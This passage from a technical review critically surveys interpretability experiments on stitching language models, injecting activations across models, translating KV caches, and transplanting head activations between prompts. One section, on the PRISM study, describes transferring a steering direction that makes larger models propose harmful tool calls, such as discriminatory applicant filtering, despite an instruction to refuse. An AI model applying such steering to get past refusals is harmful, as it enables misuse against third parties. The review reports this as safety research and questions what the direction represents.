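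Their remedy is to train the map on images that look alike to the donor but perhaps not to the recipient:

1. Take a real image and record the donor's state at the join.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it, over 200 steps, until it gives the donor almost the same state.
3. Train the map on these synthetic images, using the recipient's own response to them as the target.
4. Test the stitched network on real images.

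If both networks rely on the same features, the recipient will respond to a synthetic image much as it does to the original. If the donor relies on only a few pixels, the synthetic image may be noise apart from those pixels, so the map can learn nothing useful from the recipient's response. With this procedure, agreement for the pixel-trained donor soon fell to chance as the join moved deeper. The procedure didn't help when the map was trained on hard labels, because those don't come from the recipient.

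The method also couldn't find a good map from a network to itself, as it should have, when tested with soft labels and a larger vision transformer. The tests cover only image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of functional similarity exists to compare their results with.

### Exchanging only the shared part

The last section suggested moving one feature of a state and leaving the rest in place. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, does this in both directions between two networks. Suppose the donor's state on one input is $a$ and the recipient's state on another is $b$. Each network gets its own trained rotation, $Q_f$ or $Q_g$, which gathers the information that affects behaviour into the first few entries. For states of equal length, the exchange is

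$$b' = Q_g^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_g\,b + D\,Q_f\,a\big],$$

where $D$ keeps those first entries and sets the others to zero. The recipient continues from $b'$, and the exchange succeeds if it then behaves as the donor's information implies. The training also includes exchanges in the opposite direction and between two runs of the same network, and the final score is that of the worst direction.

Grant compared this two-way exchange with stitching in small recurrent networks that had learned to count tokens and produce the same number of responses. Stitching transferred the behaviour almost perfectly even when the map could carry only two directions, whereas the two-way exchange needed about four. Stitching is less demanding for two reasons. It can use directions in the donor's state that have no effect on the donor's own behaviour. It also replaces the recipient's whole state, so it needs only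 one workable state for each answer, which doesn't have to be compatible with what was already in the recipient.

The method also distinguished a recurrent network from a transformer trained on the same counting task. Their states were fairly similar by CKA, but exchanging states between them mostly failed. Earlier work suggests that the exchanges failed because the transformer recounts the tokens at every step instead of carrying a running count in its state.

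The method may still let irrelevant activity through, and most of these tests used networks with 128 or fewer entries in their state. Grant also tried the method on fine-tuned versions of a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Versions tuned to be toxic matched each other better than they matched non-toxic ones, but all the versions came from the same base model, so the test doesn't show how well the method would align independently trained language models.

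### What a stitch does measure

These failures don't make stitching useless. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that the stitching penalty has an exact meaning. Let $Z_1$ be the donor's state, $Z_2$ the recipient's and $Y$ the answer. For a given family of maps and a fixed second half of the recipient, with cross-entropy as the loss $L$,

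$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\ \min_T L(h) - L(g)\Big).$$

The left side is the information about the answer that the recipient's state provides beyond what the donor's state does, counting only information that these maps and later layers can use. A penalty of zero therefore shows a useful kind of compatibility, but the two states may still differ because the donor may have kept or discarded different details.

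Compatibility is often all an engineer needs. Mai and colleagues used it to make two image models share their early layers in a system that answers questions about pictures. Running both models in full would double the computing resources needed for the image part. Sharing 14 layers and keeping 9 separate increased those resources by 40% and gave 84% of the benefit of a second model.

Almudévar and Ortega require stitches to work in both directions to support a claim of similarity. This is a sensible minimum, but the two networks trained on coloured digits also meet it, since the digit network's early layers worked in front of the colour network's later ones too. Colour and shape carry the same information about the answer in those images, so only different data can separate them, such as images in which the colour stands for one digit and the shape shows another. A more detailed task also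 helps, because Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it, but not the reverse.

### The order of the checks

The self-stitching and untrained-donor checks should come first, because later results mean little if either fails. Every check needs several runs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that training the stitching layer makes results unstable, and in one of Smith and colleagues' noise experiments, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the map's random initialization. If a stitch fails, the experimenter should try a better starting map before calling the networks incompatible.

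| Step | Check | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stitch the recipient to itself at the same layer | Accuracy rises, so the map is adapting to the data, or falls, so the map isn't training properly |
| 2 | Use an untrained donor | It does about as well as the trained one |
| 3 | Fit the map by direct matching, then continue with task-loss matching | Accuracy is low at first and high only after training on the task |
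| 4 | Compare the stitched states with the recipient's own, at the join and in later layers | A detector separates them almost completely, or the difference grows with depth |
| 5 | Join layers at very different depths | They fit as well as layers at the same depth |
| 6 | Test on inputs where two cues disagree | The stitched network follows a different cue from the intact recipient |
| 7 | Stitch in the other direction, then exchange only the shared part of the state | The transfer works in one direction only, or only when it replaces the whole state |

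## Injecting one model's activations into another

A stitched network uses only part of each model. An experimenter can also run both models on the same text and insert an internal state from the donor into the recipient partway through its run. Engineers are interested in this because AI agents might one day exchange internal states instead of written messages. The experiment tests modularity by checking whether what one model has computed about the text is useful to another model that is doing its own processing.

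### The procedure

The experimenter records the donor's state $a$ after one of its layers and translates it with a map $T$, usually fitted beforehand by direct matching. The recipient runs up to a chosen layer, where its own state is $b$. The experimenter then changes $b$ in one of three ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{replacement:}\quad & b' = T(a)\\
\text{addition:}\quad & b' = b + \alpha\,T(a)\\
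\text{blend:}\quad & b' = (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha\,T(a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The recipient's remaining layers continue from $b'$, and the recipient writes its answer.

The recipient's early layers also run, unlike in a stitched network, so the recipient may have already computed the information that the donor supplies. If the experimenter replaces the state at only one token position, the later layers can still use the recipient's own states at all the others. The injection may then succeed largely because of the recipient's own processing of the text. It may also fail because the injected state is incompatible with the recipient's states at the other positions.

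The tokens have to match, because if the two models split a word differently, the later positions no longer line up. Zhang and Xin avoided this by choosing two Pythia models with the same tokenizer and checking every prompt. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) worked with different tokenizers and used only the points in a text where a token ends in every source model.

The injection position matters because many transformers have a very large activation at the first token that depends little on the text. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that replacing this activation ruined all of the recipient's later output. The later experiments instead injected the state at the last token of a short prompt, "Answer:".

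The vector's length, or norm, matters even though each layer rescales the stream before reading it. If the translated state is 80 times too short, the next layer can still read it, but then adds an update of roughly the usual size, which swamps the translated state.

### From Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M

Zhang and Xin tested whether activations from a model with 160 million weights could help one with 410 million answer questions that require several steps of reasoning. Each of the 396 prompts contained a passage and a question. They injected the smaller model's layer 8 activations into layer 16 of the larger model. They chose these layers, each about two-thirds of the way through its model, before the final test.

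Their linear map was good by the usual measures. Its output had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the recipient's own states, and it explained about 88% of the variance in those states. The table shows how often the recipient's answer contained the right word or phrase.

| What the recipient received | Correct |
|---|---|
| No injection | 8.84% |
| Translated states, added at a strength of 0.01 | 9.26% |
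| Translated states, blended at a strength of 0.30 | 4.88% |
| Translated states as replacement | 0.25% |
| The same, corrected to the recipient's norm | 0.76% |
| Its own states, put back by the same procedure | 8.84% |
| Random vectors of the recipient's norm | 0.00% |
| Zeros | 0.25% |
| Translated states from other prompts | 0.59% |

Adding the translated vectors to the recipient's own states changed almost nothing, with an advantage of 0.42 points (95% confidence interval −0.42 to +1.26). Replacing the states with the vectors reduced the recipient's correct answers from 35 to one. The vectors had an average norm of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the recipient's states, but correcting the norm restored only about two correct answers.

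Self-injection did no harm, and random vectors of the right norm left no correct answers. States from the right prompt gave about three correct answers and states from other prompts (the shuffled control) gave about two, so the experiment detected no information specific to the prompt. These results don't support Zhang and Xin's conclusion that the remaining signal depends on using the right prompt's states.

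Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.97 are still about 13 degrees apart. If each has length 68.7, the distance between them is about 16 units, or 23% of their length. States for different questions usually have a lot in common, so the part that distinguishes one question from another could easily be smaller than this error. Later layers can also magnify the error, as they can with stitching.

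### How much the failure proves

The recipient's score was near the minimum to begin with, so the test might not have detected useful communication of any kind. In another condition, the recipient answered from the question and a text the donor had written about the passage. The recipient got 8.33% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from its score with the original passage.

The recipient also had the whole prompt already, and the donor was the smaller model, so the donor had little to contribute. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, a 2026 audit of five models that received another model's cached keys and values, suggests that this matters. The content of the cache had a large effect where the recipient needed information that only the other model had, and a limited or undetectable effect elsewhere.

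Zhang and Xin trained the map on activations scaled to length one, so its outputs did not match the recipient's norm. Replacing the recipient's activations with the uncorrected outputs was therefore bound to fail, and it did exactly as badly as inserting zeros. The addition test was too weak to show much either way. Even if they had first rescaled the translated vector to the recipient's norm, adding it at a strength of 0.01 would have changed the state by only about 1% of its length.

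These objections mostly concern the failure to improve answers. The damage from norm-corrected replacement is better established, because the recipient lost an ability that it kept when given its own states. But the particular map may have caused the damage, since Chen and colleagues' Pythia hybrids still predicted text reasonably well. Measuring the recipient's perplexity on ordinary text after injection would show whether the map is generally poor or loses only the information these questions require.

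A better test would give the donor a fact that the recipient can't see, then compare the right message with one from another example. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) compared right and wrong messages between language-model agents. On a set of mathematics problems, the right messages raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15.0 points, but messages from the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3. On easier problems, the right messages lowered accuracy by 1.0 point overall, which combined a general loss of 6.2 points with a gain of 5.2 points from their content. A message can therefore carry useful information even when its overall effect is close to zero.

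### Four models and one causal effect

Cárdenas Piepereit removed one of these weaknesses by not showing the recipient model the question. The study, first released in August 2026 and revised in November, used Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The first three are ordinary text generators, while FLAN-T5 has a separate encoder that reads in both directions.

The similarity scores already conflicted. CKA similarity between the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was about 0.01 after training but 0.81 when both had random weights, probably because a few very large activations dominated the score. A measure based only on whether the same texts are neighbours in both models was 0.18–0.30 for the trained pair and about 0.05 for the untrained one.

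Cárdenas Piepereit then trained a small nonlinear network to translate states from one model's middle layer to another's, and tested whether the translated state for each of 20 new questions was closest to the recipient's own state for the same question. Chance accuracy was 5%. In the last test, the recipient's prompt was only "Answer:". The translated state was injected at the prompt's last token, and the recipient generated 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the recipient's representation of the generated text was closest to the correct question.

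| Donor and recipient | Right state found | Right question, after injection | Right question, after injecting another question's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

All three pairs of text generators passed the retrieval test, but only one showed a causal effect, and the evidence for it is weak. Each pair had 30 trials, and this one succeeded in seven (23.3%), with a confidence interval from 10% to 40% and a corrected p-value of 0.047. The 30 trials came from only ten questions, each tried three times. The seven successes could have come from as few as three questions, in which case the p-value would exaggerate the evidence.

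Even in the successful trials, Phi-3 usually didn't answer the question. Given the state for "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle, and given the state for a question about the wheels of a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit says that the "vehicle" of a representation moved but not its meaning. A simpler description is that the general topic transferred but the details did not.

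It is unclear why both transfers to Mistral failed. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests the model's size, the choice of layer, the lack of instruction tuning, or the compression of its weights to 4 bits. Compression alone is an unlikely explanation, because Phi-3's weights were also compressed to 4 bits. The experiment lacked a control that injects Mistral's own state for the question. If that also had no effect, the problem would be the injection, not the translation.

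Kim and colleagues had more success with single states. They connected five models of 1.7 to 7 billion weights through a shared space, using one pair of linear adapters per model. They standardized each model's activations before translation and reversed this step before insertion, so that the inserted state matched the scale of the recipient's own activations. This state replaced the recipient's middle-layer state at the last token. The recipient predicted the same next token as it would have from its own state 72–88% of the time, which was 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points more often than the two models agreed when each ran alone.

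This test is easier because Kim and colleagues chose models whose states were already known to align well, had the recipient predict only one token, and apparently left the recipient's states in place at all earlier positions. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the recipient's own processing of the text. Inserting a translated state from a different text would show how much of it does.

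### Moving a direction

A direction is easier to move than a state, because the recipient keeps its own state and only receives a push. Suppose that a linear map predicts the recipient's state as $Wa + c$. Pushing the donor's state along a direction $d$ changes the prediction by

$$\big(W(a+d)+c\big) - \big(Wa+c\big) = Wd .$$

The constant $c$ cancels, so an error in the average state doesn't matter. The length of $Wd$ doesn't matter much either, since the experimenter can choose how strongly to inject the vector into the recipient. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors between models in much the same way.

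Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used this method on models that can use software tools. They gave a smaller model harmful requests, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, and found the direction in which its activations differed when it was more likely to propose a harmful tool call. They then transferred this direction to a larger model of the same family, using a linear map fitted only on harmless requests.

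Adding the direction should make harmful calls more common, and subtracting it should make them rarer. The addition tests included an instruction to refuse unethical requests, while the subtraction tests did not. The map error in the table is zero for a perfect map and normally about one for a map that only predicts the average.

| Donor and recipient | Map error | Change after adding (points) | Change after subtracting (points) |
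|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 to 27 billion weights | 0.33 | +76.0 | Not tested |
| Ministral 3, 8 to 14 billion | 0.25 | +3.6 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 0.60 | +27.5 | −35.2 |

A map's accuracy did not predict the size of the effect. The Ministral map was the most accurate and had the smallest effects. The Llama map missed more than half of the variance, yet the direction it transferred strongly changed the behaviour of a model almost nine times the donor's size. Together with the Pythia result, this shows that a map with a poor overall fit can still preserve the one direction that matters, and that a good fit does not guarantee that the map keeps the information a task needs.

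Random directions of the same length changed the larger models' rates by at most 1.6 points, which rules out a general effect of disturbing the stream. This also suggests that directions tolerate imperfect maps because a modest error in an arbitrary direction does little. When the recipient's own state is replaced, it can no longer limit the damage from such errors.

Other controls cast doubt on what the direction represents. In the largest Llama model, a direction fitted to shuffled labels raised harmful calls by 46.5 points, more than the transferred direction did. In Ministral, a direction fitted to how often the model called any tool had larger effects than the transferred one when added or subtracted. In all three small models, the directions for "harmful call" and "any call" were almost identical when fitted on the same harmful requests, with cosines above 0.99. The transferred direction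 may largely represent a tendency to act instead of replying in text.

The size of the effects also depends on which AI model judged the calls. For the largest Llama model, the reduction ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points. Even a perfect measurement would reveal little about communication, because the intervention is the same for every prompt and the recipient still has to read the request and compose the call itself.

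### Translating a whole cache

In the opposite case, the recipient hasn't read the prompt and depends on the donor for everything in it. *BridgeKV* (Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) has a large model read the prompt and a smaller one write the answer. This saves time because a model reads a prompt once but runs again for every token it writes. With Llama models of 8 and 1 billion weights, a typical request took 2.96 seconds, compared with 8.83 for the large model alone and 2.80 for the small one.

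The translator converts a KV cache, which is far larger than a single state. The 8-billion-weight model's cache has 65,536 numbers per prompt token, while the smaller model's has 16,384, arranged in half as many layers. For each of the smaller model's layers, the translator combines about three neighbouring layers of the larger model and converts the result with a linear map plus a small nonlinear correction. Before converting the keys, it undoes the rotation that encodes their positions, and afterwards it applies the smaller model's own rotation, so the same map works at every position.

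Behnam and colleagues trained the translator on two goals at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} .$$

The first term makes the translated cache resemble the one the small model would have produced. The second makes the small model's predictions resemble the large model's. In some settings, they also trained the small model a little. Zhang and Xin used only a goal of the first kind and recommend training for use in the recipient as the next step.

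Behnam and colleagues tested six pairs of models on five sets of questions, dialogues and documents. In all 30 combinations, the small model did better with the translated cache than a fine-tuned copy of it that processed the prompt itself. In 12 of them, they trained only the translator and kept both models frozen. The relative gains ranged from 0.2% to 8.4%, and in the best case the method closed 80% of the gap to the large model.

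Some of this gain may come from the first token of each answer, which the large model also writes, rather than from the cache. The small model's answers average only four to six tokens on the two question-answering sets, one of which showed the largest gain, 8.4%. Giving the ordinary small model the same first token would be an easy control. The first token's effect should be negligible on the two document-summary sets, where answers run to hundreds of tokens and the method still did better.

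The translator may also learn part of the task, as a stitching layer can. It has 118 million weights for the pair above, and Behnam and colleagues trained a separate translator for every pair and dataset. The fine-tuned small model had the same number of trainable weights, which is a good control for capacity, but it didn't learn from the large model's predictions. Passing the small model's own cache through a translator trained the same way would show how much the large model's processing of each prompt contributes.

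Still, the success is less surprising than the size of the cache might suggest. The small model's attention heads only read the translated values, which don't overwrite the stream of the token it is writing. The heads also average over many positions, which may even out some of the errors. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also adds to what the recipient can attend to, by placing translated final-layer states in front of its input. Without any training, this method was the best or joint best in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

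The recipient can also gain more when it lacks the text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that another trained cache translator beat both communication baselines in 33 of 36 comparisons where the recipient lacked the text. Its adapters, like those of Behnam and colleagues, work only for the pair of models they were trained on.

In BridgeKV, the translated cache had to be similar to the recipient's own cache, but similarity alone did not guarantee good answers. In one test with Llama models of 3 and 1 billion weights, training on the task without first aligning the caches scored 24 to 28 for overlap with the correct answers. Aligning them first raised the score to 65.4, and including the large model's predictions at that stage added only 0.3 points. Beyond that point, some more flexible translators matched the cache better without producing better answers.

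## Moving activations into a different prompt or task

An experimenter can also transplant activations between two prompts in the same model. The donor and recipient activations then share the same coordinates, so the experiment needs no stitching layer and directly tests whether a part carries a reusable operation. For example, if an attention head carries the instruction "add", inserting its activation from an addition prompt should make the model add when given a subtraction prompt.

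Suppose an experimenter transplants a head's activation from the donor prompt 2 + 6 into the recipient prompt 9 − 4. If the model still answers 5, the transplant moved nothing relevant. If it answers 8, the head carried the donor's answer. Only 13 would mean that the head carried addition. When both prompts use the same numbers, the last two cases give the same answer, so the experimenter needs controls to tell them apart.

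### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Quirke separates four claims that researchers often run together:

1. **Necessity:** removing the head harms the task.
2. **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read from the head's activation what the prompt asks for.
3. **Same-prompt repair:** after removal, putting back the head's own activation repairs the damage.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer:** the activation makes a different prompt follow the donor's operation, and does so more than matched controls.

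The study covers three models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of short tasks: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. Quirke ran the full transfer test on about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task family.

The first three kinds of evidence were fairly easy to find. With a sixth family, factual questions, included, 13 of 18 combinations had a set of five heads whose removal clearly harmed one family more than the others. Classifiers could identify the family from the activations of such sets with 76–93% accuracy. But random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well, so decodability does little to distinguish the selected heads from others.

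In the clock-time example from the first section, removing Qwen's top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm), and no other family lost more than 0.486. Restoring the leading head at the prompt's tokens produced the 82% repair, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. The head therefore acts mainly while the model reads the question, which is where one would look for an instruction to add.

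Moving this head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as likely. In the same-computation control, the rise was 1.338 nats, or a factor of 3.8. Even wrong answers in impossible formats became more likely. This is less surprising given that the head is in the model's first layer, so its input represents only the words themselves, with no earlier layer to compute what they ask for.

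The other heads that passed the repair test also failed to transfer an operation. The table shows some of them.

| Heads moved | Same-prompt repair | Change in the donor operation's answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times, one head | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, digit properties, one head | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison, one head | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Mistral, comparison, one head | 0.95 | +0.126 |
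| Mistral, dates, one head | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates, five heads | 0.98 | −0.006 |

Some of these failures are weak evidence. Removing the Llama digit head raises the loss by only 0.118 nats, so moving its state could hardly have reversed an answer. The five Mistral date heads provide better evidence, because removing them raises the loss by 0.901 nats, yet moving their states between "before" and "after" questions didn't change any answers.

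### Whether the test could have succeeded

In the first of two positive controls, Quirke took an average task direction from examples and inserted it into Qwen as it processed a prompt that didn't specify which comparison to make. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same direction never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

For the second control, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract single digits, using three random seeds. One network stored the requested operation in a compact representation, and intervening on it overrode the prompt 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two formed no compact representation, so the test had nothing to detect.

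Both controls changed the residual stream rather than a head's output, so they don't show that the head transplants in the large models could have worked. Quirke therefore concludes only that the tested heads did not carry a portable operation, and doesn't claim that the models lack one. Feed-forward blocks and larger groups of heads remain untested, each family has only 25 items, and most of the head transfers have no confidence intervals.

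Quirke also tested Qwen on problems such as (a + b) × c, adding a direction that separated inner addition from inner subtraction. In 32 trials switching from addition to subtraction and 32 the other way, the model never gave the other operation's answer. The upper confidence limit on the rate of such answers is 11%, which rules out a large effect. However, the intervention barely changed the output in one of the two sets of trials, so that null result is weaker evidence.

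### Function vectors

There is good evidence that some states do carry a task into a new prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such states from prompts that teach a task by example, such as a list of words paired with their opposites. Their method has four steps:

1. Run many prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
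2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the right answer gains in probability.
3. Pick the heads with the largest gains across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.
4. Add this sum to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contains no examples, about a third of the way through the model.

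With $\mathcal A$ for the chosen heads and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ for head $h$'s average output on task $t$, the function vector is

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal A} \bar a_h^{\,t}.$$

The set contained 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and 100 heads in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation.

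| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These scores count only words the model gets right when given ten proper examples, so 83.8% is close to a recovery fraction. The choice of heads matters. Adding GPT-J's whole average state instead of the selected heads' outputs brought accuracy without examples to only 9.5%. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When completing a sentence that begins 'The word "x" means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% without it.

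A function vector seems to select an operation that the rest of the model carries out. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2-2B on a task that requires following the pattern ABA. A function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.5%. Switching off later heads that read out the answer reduced accuracy to 13%, even though the vector was still present. It follows that a vector can only trigger what the model is able to do. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), vectors for naming a word's general category succeeded 8.5% of the time in a Llama model and 90.2% in a Gemma model.

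Todd and colleagues also tested composability. Given a list of countries, a model can copy the first one, copy the last one, or name the capital of the first one. If function vectors combine like separate instructions, then

$$v_{\text{last capital}} \approx v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}.$$

With the combined vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the vector extracted directly from examples of that task and 32% for the examples themselves. The same arithmetic failed for other tasks, such as translating the last word into French, where the combined vector scored 6% and examples scored 45%. Selecting an item and transforming it are therefore separable instructions for some transformations but not all.

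Later work has found other limits. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports 80–90% accuracy for vectors that make a model pick out the negating word in a sentence, but only 0–50% for vectors that make it resolve the negation. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found no function vectors that worked without examples in Gemma 3 models.

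### Filling a gap or overriding a request

Todd and colleagues inserted a function vector into a prompt with little or no information about the task, so nothing in the prompt conflicted with it. Quirke's transplanted heads had to override an explicit request that the rest of the model had also processed. In the positive control in Qwen, the same vector succeeded in the first situation and failed in the second, which suggests that a conflicting request matters a great deal.

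The two methods differ in other ways too. Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which cancels the details of individual prompts. They chose heads for their ability to restore a task and combined at least ten of them. Quirke moved the state from a single prompt with all its details, using no more than five heads, chosen because removing them did damage.

Averaging can leave the format of the original prompts in a task vector. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) added an antonym vector while a model processed a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms and French translation. Without the vector, the model normally translated. Vectors from prompts in the same format as the mixed prompt worked best, while those from French or multiple-choice prompts could bring that format along with the task. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) says that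 earlier work on task directions doesn't by itself distinguish a fixed direction from an operation that depends on the input.

In at least one case, activations copied from another prompt can override an explicit request. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model with 70 billion weights to find, say, the vehicle in a list. They then copied in the queries of 79 attention heads from another prompt, which asked for the fruit in a different list. The model picked the fruit in the first list 86.3% of the time. Queries from the same number of random heads never had this effect, and those from function-vector heads had it 0.2% of the time.

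The heads can't just have carried the donor's answer, because that answer wasn't in the recipient's list. Queries still worked 80% of the time when the donor's list contained no fruit. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model pick a fruit or a vehicle 65% of the time. This is close to the reusable operation that Quirke looked for and did not find.

Several of Sharma and colleagues' choices probably helped. They selected the heads by training a mask to make the transfer succeed, and they report that moving a single head often had too little effect because the other heads counteracted it. They also moved only the queries, so the transplant could change the request while the recipient's own keys and values still supplied the items. Quirke moved head outputs, which mix the request with the donor's list.

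The heads hardly worked for finding a word that rhymes (4.1%), and their effect almost vanished when the question came before the list. In that case the model seems to mark each matching item as it reads it, so changing the request at the end comes too late. Removing these heads cut accuracy on the selection task to 22.5%, but removing the heads found for counting left 89.8% on that task. The model can thus answer the same request in different ways, depending on the prompt, and a transplant tests only one of them.

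### Moving between two formats of one question

Some transplants move activations between prompts that present the same task in different ways. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct calls 9.11 larger than 9.8 in some prompt formats but not in others. Sandoval copied layer 10's attention output from a prompt the model answered correctly into one it got wrong. The model then answered correctly in all 1,000 trials. Copying the whole layer produced gibberish, and copying the attention output from layer 9 or 11 didn't help.

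Sandoval also reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough, while seven were not and odd-numbered heads never worked. Sandoval concludes that transformers organize their heads by even and odd numbers. This is very hard to believe, because head numbers are largely arbitrary, and such a perfect split more likely comes from the procedure. The paper also contradicts itself about whether a subset of heads is enough and about which prompt format fails.

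The 1,000 runs of one question amount to nearly one observation, because a model at temperature 0 gives the same answer to the same prompt. Only two of the five pairs of numbers tested produced the error, and the transplant fixed one of them. The donor and recipient prompts also had the same answer, so the transplanted attention may have carried only "9.8". A donor prompt in the working format but with other numbers would show whether the transplant had carried anything about the comparison.

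### Moving what an operation works on

Two studies from 2026 moved the input of an operation rather than the operation itself. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used stories such as "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden". To say where the ball is, a model has to find its owner and then use the owner's name to look up a place. Kale et al. call the owner's name a key, but it isn't an attention head's key vector.

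They copied the state at the last token of one story's prompt into another story and arranged the facts so that each explanation predicts a different answer:

| What the state carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | Office |
| The key, "Alice" | Garden, where Alice is in the recipient's story |
| The position of the donor's fact in the list | Kitchen, which is at that position in the recipient's story |
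| None of these | Hall |

The strength of the key is the change in garden's score minus the change in hall's:

$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}).$$

The subtraction removes any general tendency of the transplant to make all places more or less likely, the problem that spoiled Quirke's clock-time result.

In all twelve models, the key effect grew through the layers and then dropped across a layer that contains attention, while the donor's own answer grew stronger. A state taken just before that layer made the model look up Alice in the new story, while one taken after it mostly carried over the donor's answer, "office". Whether a state is portable can therefore depend on a single layer, and a researcher who transplants at the wrong depth would miss the key or mistake a finished answer for an operation.

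The transplanted state carried the key and also a pointer to the position. When the experimenters gave Alice a new place in the recipient's story, that place ranked first among seven candidates 67–86% of the time in three models, compared with 14% by chance. When the key and the position pointed to different places, the state still favoured the key, but the key's place ranked first only 28–39% of the time.

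Most of these models are hybrids, which replace many attention layers with recurrent ones. Kale and colleagues also swapped the places stored for two people in the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In Nemotron-H, this raised the odds of the swapped place by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.06 when they swapped two places unrelated to the question. Only four of the seven hybrids tested showed such an effect, and it usually shifted the odds without changing the model's top answer. All of the tasks used generated lists of facts, so it is unclear how the results apply to natural text.

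Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, asked whether one stored state serves many later operations, much as one software interface serves many programs. They gave models a text describing, for example, the contents of a program's memory, and saved the hidden state before the model was told which operation to perform, such as updating, copying or verifying a value. They trained encoders to compress this state into short codes that predict the model's response to each operation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, one code for all operations gave a more compact description than a separate code for each.

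The transplant inserted the shared code from one text, the donor, into the model's run on another. The score averages whether the answer changed as intended, whether unrelated information was preserved, and whether the model avoided copying irrelevant details from the donor. The score was 0.88 for donors from the same family of tasks, 0.78 for donors from another family and 0.53 for matched random donors.

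These averages overstate the success of weak transplants. An insertion that had no effect would fail the first test but pass the other two, scoring 0.67. The random donors scored lower than that, and the result for donors from another family is less impressive than it looks. The scores for each test are more informative. The shared code changed the answer as intended 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the operation-specific codes.

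Ma and colleagues also blocked the paths through which later parts of the model appeared to read the code. This removed 75% of the transplant's effect, while blocking similar paths that they had not identified as reading the code removed 15%. To check the whole method, they applied it to 16 small networks whose internal organization they knew. It classified 14 correctly, but it found a shared interface in one of the 12 networks that had none. This false-positive rate of 8.3% was above the 5% they had set as acceptable.

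### Reusing and combining circuits

If an operation is reusable, different tasks should also use the same heads for it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One is the task that Zhang and Nanda used, in which the model continues "John gave a book to" with the other person's name. In the other, the model reads about three coloured objects and names the colour of one of them. Merullo et al. swapped activations between prompts to find each task's circuit, the set of heads responsible for the answer. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads (78%).

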